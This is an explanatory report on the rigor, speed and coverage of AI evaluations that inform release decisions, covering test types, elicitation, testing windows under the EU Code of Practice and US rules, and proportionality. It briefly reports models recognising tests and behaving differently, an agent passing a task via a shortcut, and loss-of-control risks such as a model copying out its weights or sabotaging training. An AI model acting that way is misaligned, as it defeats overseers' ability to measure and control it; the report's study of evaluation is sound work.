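# Rigor, speed and coverage in AI evaluations for governance decisions

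## What AI evaluations are, and what rigor, speed and coverage mean

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or helps people do. These can differ. For example, a chatbot may be able to write an insulting letter but never write one unless asked, and its letter may be no more insulting than one the user would have written alone.

AI companies evaluate a new model before they release it, and the results directly affect the release. Leading companies have safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy (or, in some places, a rule) requires extra safeguards. A company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, and such testing is the dominant method of analysing the risks of these models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).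 The results also matter financially. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, puts the cost of these systems at billions of dollars.

The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of this testing themselves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Apollo Research tests models mainly for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By NIST's account, the US AI Safety Institute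 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. Its current remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes testing under voluntary agreements with developers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research.

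### Four kinds of evaluation, from cheap to costly

A question set is the cheapest kind of evaluation. For example, evaluators give the model several hundred school chemistry questions, and a script marks the answers. They can then test another model on the same questions for little more than the cost of computing time. A standardized test like this, used to compare models, is called a benchmark.

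Tasks for AI agents cost more. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and software together "scaffolding", the usual term in the field. Evaluators might ask an agent to book a three-day rail trip within a budget on a mock travel website. Somebody has to build the website and write the code that checks the booking, and every attempt uses computing time. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800 in fees.

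In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to make a model misbehave. A tester might spend two days trying to talk a shop's chatbot into handing over a discount code, and the expense is the tester's time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) ranks expert judgment as the highest-quality form of human evaluation, but says it is so expensive and slow that teams mostly use it to check cheaper measures. Red-teaming also tends to stop once the model misbehaves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search, so they usually don't show how much difference the model made.

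An uplift study supplies that comparison. Researchers recruit, say, 200 people who have never mended a bicycle, randomly assign half to work with the model and half to use only web search, and count the working bicycles in each group at the end. The difference is the uplift. (Usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for a change between model versions, with no human participants in the comparison.) Such a study is often the gold standard, meaning the most direct affordable measurement of the outcome of interest. But recruiting and supervising that many people takes far more time and money than marking a written quiz on bicycle repair. A quiz used instead to save time and money would be a proxy evaluation.

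The order of cost is rough. A large set of agent tasks can easily cost more to build than a week of red-teaming.

### What makes a test rigorous

Rigor is the degree to which a test's result is accurate, repeatable and informative about the world outside the test. A large part of rigor is validity, which is whether the result supports the conclusion people draw from it.

Internal validity is whether a study's result is correct for the setting it tested. If people in the web-search group use a chatbot on their phones, the bicycle study will understate what the model adds. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this contamination among the threats specific to AI trials, along with companies updating the model halfway through the study. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test. A trial with engineering students and flat tyres may tell us little about the general public and broken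 gears. A study can have both kinds of validity and still measure the wrong thing. For agent tasks, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two exact conditions for measuring the right thing. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the scoring code should record a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. An agent that happens to find the address of the mock website's confirmation page, and so passes without booking anything, violates the second condition.

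*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes two kinds of repeatability. A result is reproducible if other people get it again from the same data with the same analysis, and replicable if a new study of the same question with new data supports it. A result can also depend on choices in the analysis. When researchers reanalysed the data of published social and behavioural studies using other defensible methods, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% came close to the original number. Those percentages can't be assumed to apply to AI testing, but they suggest some caution where a policy sets its threshold at a particular score.

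Some researchers want "rigor" to mean more than correct method. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) distinguish six facets, including correct method, clarity about the concept being tested, and support for the conclusions drawn. They complain that a team can run a benchmark without error and then claim far more than it showed. Regulators have their own legal definitions, which are covered later in this report.

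Two further numbers describe how well a test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a test flags 8 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also clears 81 of the 90 harmless models, its specificity is 90%, and 9 of the 17 models it flags are harmless.

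An evaluation can do harm by overstating a model's risk or by understating it. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reports that in 2024 OpenAI could deploy only models that it rated "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and that it rated o1-preview "medium" both for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A wrong rating would have led OpenAI either to withhold a harmless model by rating it "high" or to release a dangerous one by rating it "medium".

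An evaluation with high sensitivity but low specificity can be badly misleading. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a red-team campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of surviving the campaign and a safe model has a 90% chance, so a model's survival cuts the odds that it is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign also breaks 90% of safe models, survival doesn't change those odds.

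### Existence proofs and upper bounds

If the agent books the rail trip once in ten attempts, that success is an existence proof, which shows that the model can do the task in the stated setup. If it fails all ten times, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it a clumsy browser. Ten failures therefore fall well short of an upper bound, which is a result supporting the claim that a model cannot do more than a stated amount.

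The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The usual methods are better prompts, further training and tools, according to one company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case where elicitation made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded on 5% of the problems in a test of exploiting one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on 100% when it could try repeatedly. The first result alone would have led readers to badly underestimate the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration unless it includes an account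 of the elicitation used.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude from this that evaluations can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum, since no principled method shows whether evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. Apollo Research raised much the same concern in 2024, saying it knew of no way to quantify how hard a team had tried to draw out a model's abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests still cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. It adds that some models now recognize when they are being tested and act differently. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo declined to treat the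 results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

It would be easy to go from here to the view that failures show nothing at all, and that goes too far. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it gives harmful output on a share *p* of prompts, or on only half that share. If *n* independent prompts all come back clean, the odds on the worse hypothesis are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

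AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With *n* at 520 and *p* at 1%, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. With *p* at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and at one in 100,000 it is so close to 1 that a clean result is nearly worthless. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts at the 1% rate and, by the same formula, about 139,000 at one in 100,000. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore large enough to test for common harms but not for rare catastrophic ones. Kaur, who works in the research arm of a security company, assumes independent trials, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would invalidate the calculation.

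I think the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

Kaur's run of tests with no harmful results is evidence about how often harm occurs under one procedure. Barnett and Thiergart ask whether any procedure could elicit the ability, and Kaur agrees that such a run, however long, barely changes the probability that one could.

Barnett and Thiergart also describe one case where evaluators can set something like an upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities. When the concern is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out those abilities, and they can gain that advantage by testing versions of the model that attackers never see. Developers do provide such versions. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US centre frequently receives models with reduced safeguards or none. The limit holds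 only against attackers of a certain skill, and it weakens if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart see no equivalent for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

The common saying that one success shows danger while many failures do not show safety is roughly right, but a success shows only ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it leaves open when a model would attempt the task, how reliably it would succeed, and whether the conditions of its release would let harm follow. Likewise, gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden danger exists. As a modest remedy, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each measured capability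 as a lower bound, together with the elicitation that produced it.

### Why the three aims compete

Coverage is the share of relevant risks and risk scenarios that a set of evaluations examines. Even ten excellent chemistry tests, for example, do not cover cyberattacks. Developers can miss risks they are not looking for, so the Singapore Consensus recommends fast, broad screening before release.

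Rigor and coverage both take staff, computing budget and time. A team of six evaluators with an eight-week testing window, the time between getting access to a model and the decision their results inform, has 48 person-weeks. Apollo Research wrote in November 2024 that a single suite of high-quality evaluations can take a small team several months of full-time work. Three people working for four months would spend about 50 person-weeks. The six evaluators could therefore build roughly one good suite, or look at ten risks for less than five person-weeks each. A longer testing window would make this choice easier but delay the decision.

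Apollo's name for the wider problem was the "evals gap": the evaluations that rigorous safety claims require could outpace, in number and quality, the ones that exist. Its staff had found broad agreement among developers, government institutes and academics that coverage was low, and that existing tests could only spot-check a risk domain. That finding came from conversations, as Apollo acknowledged, and not from a systematic survey. Its example of the labour involved was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems that many people used as a proxy for a model's ability to work autonomously. A significant number of the problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve, which made the published scores misleading, and the repair required many skilled engineers to check problems by hand. (Measured costs of such checking come later.)

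Apollo also estimated that running evaluations is often only a small part of the total effort, perhaps a tenth, though this is a practitioner's rule of thumb. If a finished suite takes five person-weeks to run, the six evaluators could run nine suites in their window, provided that somebody had already built them. The trade-off between rigor and coverage is sharpest when the suites have to be built within the window.

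Evaluation suites built in advance become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. More capable models can also do more things, so evaluators have more to cover and harder tasks to design. Apollo concluded that funders should pay for building evaluations and for the science behind them, as well as for running them. How to divide the money among these remains in dispute.

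How much rigor is worth waiting for depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before. It also depends on how long the decision can wait, which evaluators seldom control.

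## How long the decision waits: deadlines and testing windows

A test result can change a release only if it arrives beforehand or if somebody can still restrict the model afterwards. Evaluators therefore need to know when their results are due and what happens to the model if they miss that date.

### What the rules allow

The most detailed time limits are in the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out commitments for companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to give their own evaluation teams and independent outside evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. An appendix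 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Since the figure is only an example, a company could argue that a familiar test needs less time, and an evaluator with a new method could argue for more.

Companies that sign the Code must also give the EU AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report documents the risks, the tests and the reasons for going ahead. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the full test results, the account of elicitation or the sample outputs, so the AI Office may not see these until three weeks after the public gets the model. It can still act on them at that point. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's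 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information, get access to a model or have it recalled begin on 2 August 2026.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), giving security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. Public release may come later still. The framework applies only to models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, as determined by the director of the National Security Agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects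 that one agency would both set the standard and judge who meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The Federation proposes adding independent assessors, but concedes that they would need more time.

Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, and it is still in committee. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models for review before first release and again after substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but they could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline.

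| Rule | Force | Time allowed | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, time for evaluation teams | Voluntary commitment | At least 20 business days, as an example | The company must still judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds |
| EU Code, Model Report | Voluntary commitment | Due by market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The model may already be on sale; the Commission can use its powers under the AI Act |
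| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory, if Congress passes it | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release |

The European period is a minimum and the American one, set by the executive order, is a maximum, although they are similar in length because thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days. A developer that gave the government two days with its model would be within the terms of the order.

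### What evaluators have had in practice

Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI's GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. People involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, and sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said automation had saved time, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

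Automation saves time, but it only partly answers the complaint, because it can run tests but can't recruit the outside experts that some of them need. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests need outside experts, custom datasets and fine-tuning (further training of the model on chosen examples). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this work only on older, less capable models.

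The figures of six months and "days" both come from one newspaper report, and two points are too few to establish a trend. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys what companies and evaluators have published. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one week in 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less, roughly a quarter of the Code's example. Across the survey, access ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues noted some recent improvement, but in January 2026 they still described evaluators as getting days rather than weeks.

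American evaluators don't even have a right to that. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit the firms' access or choose not to use them, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* pointed out in November 2026.

### How a short window shapes the tests

Suppose six evaluators get a new model on Monday morning and must deliver a report by Friday evening, which gives them six person-weeks of work. On the rough figures given earlier, building a new test suite takes about 50 person-weeks and running a finished one takes about five, so they run an existing suite. Their coverage is therefore fixed before they see the model. If the suite dates from last year and has no tests for a risk that is new this year, their report won't cover that risk.

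Evaluators with short testing windows also have to score by script. An agent that attempts 300 tasks leaves 300 long records of its actions, and at 20 minutes each, reading them would take 100 hours. A script can check all 300 outcomes in minutes, but not the steps that led to them. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A check on the final booking may show success even though the agent made a serious mistake while booking it.

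A short testing window also limits elicitation. On Wednesday the evaluators notice that the model fails many tasks because it handles their browser tool badly. They could write a better tool, try other prompts or give the model more computing time per task, but each change means running the suite again. With two days left, they may have time for only one. Friday's score then largely reflects the first setup that worked, but readers of the report may take it as a measure of the model's full ability.

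A team with five days cannot run a new uplift study, so it uses a proxy instead, such as a written quiz.

Charnock and colleagues similarly conclude that in windows of up to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities with basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing red-teaming methods. Evaluators usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolding or repeat tests that failed. With more time, they can do these things and repeat measurements often enough to tell a real difference from chance. Charnock and colleagues base these conclusions on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They didn't compare what two teams found when given the same model for different lengths of time, so the paper doesn't show how much more evaluators would find with a given extra week.

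By the rough figures, even long testing windows are better suited to adapting existing tests than to building new ones. In 20 business days, the six evaluators have 24 person-weeks. They could run two existing suites and have 14 person-weeks left for better elicitation, repairs and repeat runs, but they could not build a new suite. In 60 calendar days, the longest period in the American bill, they would have about 51 person-weeks, which is just enough to build one suite and leaves almost no time to run it.

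A longer window also burdens the developer, whose staff have to support the evaluators for longer and whose release may be delayed. The model may also change during the 20 days, so that the evaluators report on a version nobody will use.

A developer that can't offer evaluators more time can still help them use the time they have. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can estimate directly how often it would give a certain answer, instead of collecting hundreds of answers and counting. The developer can also share information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. Such confirmation takes hardly any time, but it gave only weak assurance because METR had to take it on trust. Deeper access is less useful in a very short testing window, since a team with three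 days left can do little with permission to fine-tune a model.

### What a late result is worth

The value of a late result depends on the default rule. Under "release unless stopped", the developer may release the model on the planned date unless someone gives it a reason not to or forbids it. Under "hold until cleared", the developer can't release the model until someone approves it.

Say the window closes on day 30 and evaluators discover a dangerous ability on day 35. If the default is release, the public has had the model for five days. The discovery still helps if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, the discovery comes too late to recall the copies. If the default is to hold, the discovery can still decide whether the model goes out, and the price is five days of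 delay. (A later section works out how to weigh that price.)

The two defaults also call for different evidence. One demonstration of a dangerous capability may be enough to stop a release, and a quick test can sometimes produce one. To clear a model, the approver needs something closer to an upper bound on its dangerous capabilities, which takes much longer to support. Under a strict hold rule with a one-week window, the approver would therefore have to reject nearly every capable model or approve models on weak evidence. A release rule with the same window is easier to operate, but it lets through any danger that takes more than a week to find.

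The American AI Security Act would switch from one default to the other on a fixed date. If the government had its extension, it could insist on changes on day 59 but might have lost that power by day 61. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. A cut-off makes sense because a short-staffed agency could otherwise hold up a harmless model indefinitely, but it also means that the same staff shortage leads to unreviewed releases. Developers might even gain by handing over documents slowly, unless the final rules start the clock only when the NSA has everything it needs.

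Under the executive order, release remains the default. The White House ruled out treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance, so a worrying result on day 29 would not oblige a developer to hold back its model. Officials could still try to persuade the developer, and they may have some influence because they also help choose the trusted partners.

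A company that signs the Code may proceed only if it has itself determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. If it looked early for qualified outside evaluators and could not appoint any, it may proceed without them but must count their absence as additional uncertainty. An unfinished test should therefore make release harder to justify, but the company judges how much harder, and it loses money by waiting.

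Late results keep more of their value under the Code than under the American order, because the Code sets out what happens to them. A company must update its Model Report if new evidence seriously undermines the case for a model, and must generally update it every six months regardless for its most capable models. Outside evaluators also get access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the company can normally hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days. A company must report its model's involvement in serious incidents much sooner, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

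### Danger before the release date

A testing window tied to release may open too late. A company can use a new model to write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it, and some risks can arise during that internal use. The loss-of-control risks listed in the Code include models that replicate themselves or create other AI models on their own. Its security measures also guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages training. Even an excellent evaluation in the last 20 days before launch is too late to prevent harm during the preceding months of internal use.

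The usual remedy is to test throughout development. Companies that sign the Code promise "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access. For example, a company might run a half-day automated suite each time the computing power used in training doubles, and again before it lets employees run the model unattended. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standard for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

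This only partly answers the objection. The Code requires risk to be acceptable during development and use as well as at sale, so in principle a company should stop using a dangerous model internally. But the first full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company may be relying on quick tests for a model that its staff already use with fewer restrictions than any customer would have.

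Early testing leaves less work for the final window. Companies that sign the Code have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. If a company shared this estimate with evaluators six months ahead, the evaluators could build the new suite before the model existed and spend the window running it. Evaluators embedded in the company (discussed later) would have less need for a separate window.

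Early tests are limited because the model keeps changing after them. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee of OpenAI criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved before development has finished, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The criticism is stronger for earlier checkpoints. Early tests can protect a company during internal use and show evaluators where to look, but somebody still has to check the final version.

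### Whether the US government could meet a deadline

If a model can be released when a government review misses its deadline, the strength of the review depends on whether the agency can finish in time. CAISI, the US centre for testing AI models, has had unstable leadership this year. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director.

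The centre has not published any assessments of models since June. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing them while agencies put the executive order into effect. The story's unnamed sources said the centre was still testing models internally, so we can infer little from the halt about how many models the government can examine. But outside researchers can no longer check the centre's methods or reuse its results, and evaluators with one week and no time to build anything depend on such published work.

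Control of the centre has since moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some critics told AP they feared officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

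None of these accounts gives the number of full reviews the government can complete in a month, which is the figure that matters most for a deadline. The American AI Security Act would assign the reviews to the NSA. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations could help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

New York State launched its own testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, so it cannot test unreleased models. From January 2027 a state law, the RAISE Act, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it will not give the state's scientists access to models before release.

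## What regulators ask of an evaluation: rigour, state of the art and proportionality

A regulator that secures 20 business days for testing still has to judge whether the tests were good enough. In the European Union, the legal starting point is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act does not define "state of the art".

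According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

Much therefore depends on how lawyers read the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of it, on who inside a company manages risk, but uses the ordinary methods of EU law, considering the plain meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The Code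 calls for a reading based on purpose because AI changes so fast. On that reading, a company that repeated a test 50 times without checking whether the model had seen the answers in training could hardly defend itself by citing the number of repeats.

### How the Code defines rigor

Signatories promise evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, define this as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They give examples of how a company may show each.

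| Part of rigor | Definition in the Code | Examples of ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting", with no flaws of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real effect); control of confounding variables; keeping test data out of training; repeat runs under varied conditions; close inspection of outputs; blinding human graders or reporting how far they agree; limiting the model's ability to evade oversight |
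| External validity | Results calibrated well enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, its differences from the real world and its diversity |
| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions | Peer review or reproduction by independent parties; secure release of data, code and methods to the AI Office; use of public interfaces, standards and tools |

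These are examples, and the Code allows for the right evidence to vary with the risk and the method. It sets no minimum sample size and no required level of agreement between graders. This flexibility is sensible because the Code covers both multiple-choice quizzes and studies with hundreds of people, but it leaves a lot for companies and the AI Office to disagree about.

The entry on external validity defines it as requiring results that can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test, but all three of its examples are kinds of documentation. A company could accurately document how its mock office network differs from a real one and still not know whether success on the mock network predicts success on the real one. Such documentation might satisfy a literal reading of the examples, but a reading based on the entry's purpose would probably require some evidence that test results predict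 behaviour outside the test, at least where a release depends heavily on them.

Reproducibility in the Code is also narrower than some readers may expect. It does not include replication with new data, and a flawed test can still be reproducible.

### A new test has had little time to be checked

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, so a method that every developer has long accepted may no longer qualify.

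The requirement that an evaluation be state of the art is in tension with the requirement that it be rigorous. Developers come to accept a test by using it, and using it also reveals its faults, as happened with SWE-bench, so a test at the forefront has had the least time for people to find its faults.

Suppose a company has two tests of cyberattack ability. The first is a two-year-old set of 500 questions. Three outside groups have reproduced its results, but it is saturated, with new models all scoring about 96%. The second is a simulated office network with 40 tasks, which the company's staff finished building last month. It can still distinguish between models, but nobody else has run it and its scoring code may contain a bug.

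The company can largely meet both demands by running both tests and documenting the new one thoroughly. For internal validity, it could run each task ten times, report how much the results vary, and have two people independently read a sample of the agent's records to check that the passes are real. For external validity, it could state that nobody is watching the simulated network for intruders, and have professionals attempt the same tasks for comparison. Peer review will not be finished before launch, but the company can, within a day, securely release its test data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office, which the Code also accepts as a way to show reproducibility.

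The company must keep much of this material on file anyway. The Model Report must include all relevant results, how the company ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how scores compare with any human baselines, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a signatory relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to show that it follows the Code, it must also keep a justification for that choice. For the simulated network, the justification might be that the older test is saturated.

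Elicitation must also be at least state of the art. At a minimum, it must match what the relevant misusers could achieve and how people are likely to use the model. If customers will run the model with a web browser and a code editor, a test without those tools falls short, even if the company repeats it many times.

Documentation cannot replace a track record. The Code addresses a missing track record indirectly, by requiring that the safety margin described in the previous section also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A new test has no such history, so the natural reading is that the company needs a wider margin than it would with a proven test, though the Code gives no formula for how much wider.

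The state of the art also changes. The Code lists developments that can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, including a material improvement in evaluation methods and the discovery that earlier tests have poor external validity. A test that is good enough now may therefore have to be replaced within months. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, and to issue continuing guidance in between. The Commission's later publications have dealt more with who should manage risks and who is qualified to test than with how valid a test has to be.

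The Code recognises that a company may reach equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently, and treats this as an advance in the state of the art, so a state-of-the-art method need not be the most expensive one.

### When a simpler test is enough

In the Code's opening principles, signatories accept that they will often need at least the state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by a less advanced method. For example, a simple coding test can establish that a model cannot write a working ten-line program, and such a model will not carry out a sophisticated cyberattack.

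However, "conclusively" is a strict standard, and failed attempts rarely establish an upper bound, for the reasons given in the first section. The exception also appears only in a recital, an introductory principle that guides interpretation, and not in the commitment to state-of-the-art evaluations. A cautious company would rely on it only when the model fails badly at something much easier than the dangerous task, and would record why that failure is conclusive.

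A second route compares the new model with an older one. Say a company has put a large model through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, and now wants to release a smaller version. It may treat the smaller model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, if the smaller model scores no higher than the large one on relevant lightweight benchmarks (minor increases that add no material risk are allowed), and if no known difference between the models would materially raise the risk. The company then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. The benchmarks must still be at least state of the art.

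This saves a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the larger model's assessment carries over to the smaller one. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to put the dependent model through everything it skipped.

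### How much testing a regulator may demand

The Code asks for scrutiny proportionate to the risk. Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law that limits what a regulator can impose. Under this principle, a demand for an evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) sets out what the principle could mean for AI tests. The article grew out of workshops held by the AI Office.

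A suitable evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for this:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and noisy inputs.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a saturated or near-impossible test cannot.
- **Specific:** it is tied closely to the risk in question, for example to a step in an actual attack.
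- **Rigorous:** it follows measurement science, including validity, reliability and technical standards.

"Sensitive" and "specific" mean something different here from the statistical terms in the first section. "Rigorous" is also narrower here than in the Code, because realism is a separate criterion. All four criteria are matters of degree, and Mougan and colleagues would decide case by case how much of each is enough.

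An evaluation is necessary when no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The evaluations that meet this condition lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, where getting more information always means more burden. Burden includes the work of developing and running the evaluation, and its intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or disruption to its deployment.

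Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the minimum effectiveness is 40:

| Evaluation | Burden in person-weeks | Effectiveness out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written quiz | 1 | 30 | Not suitable |
| Simple agent tasks | 4 | 50 | Suitable and necessary |
| Unstructured red-teaming | 10 | 50 | Not necessary, because the agent tasks tell as much for less |
| Realistic simulation | 25 | 80 | Suitable and necessary |

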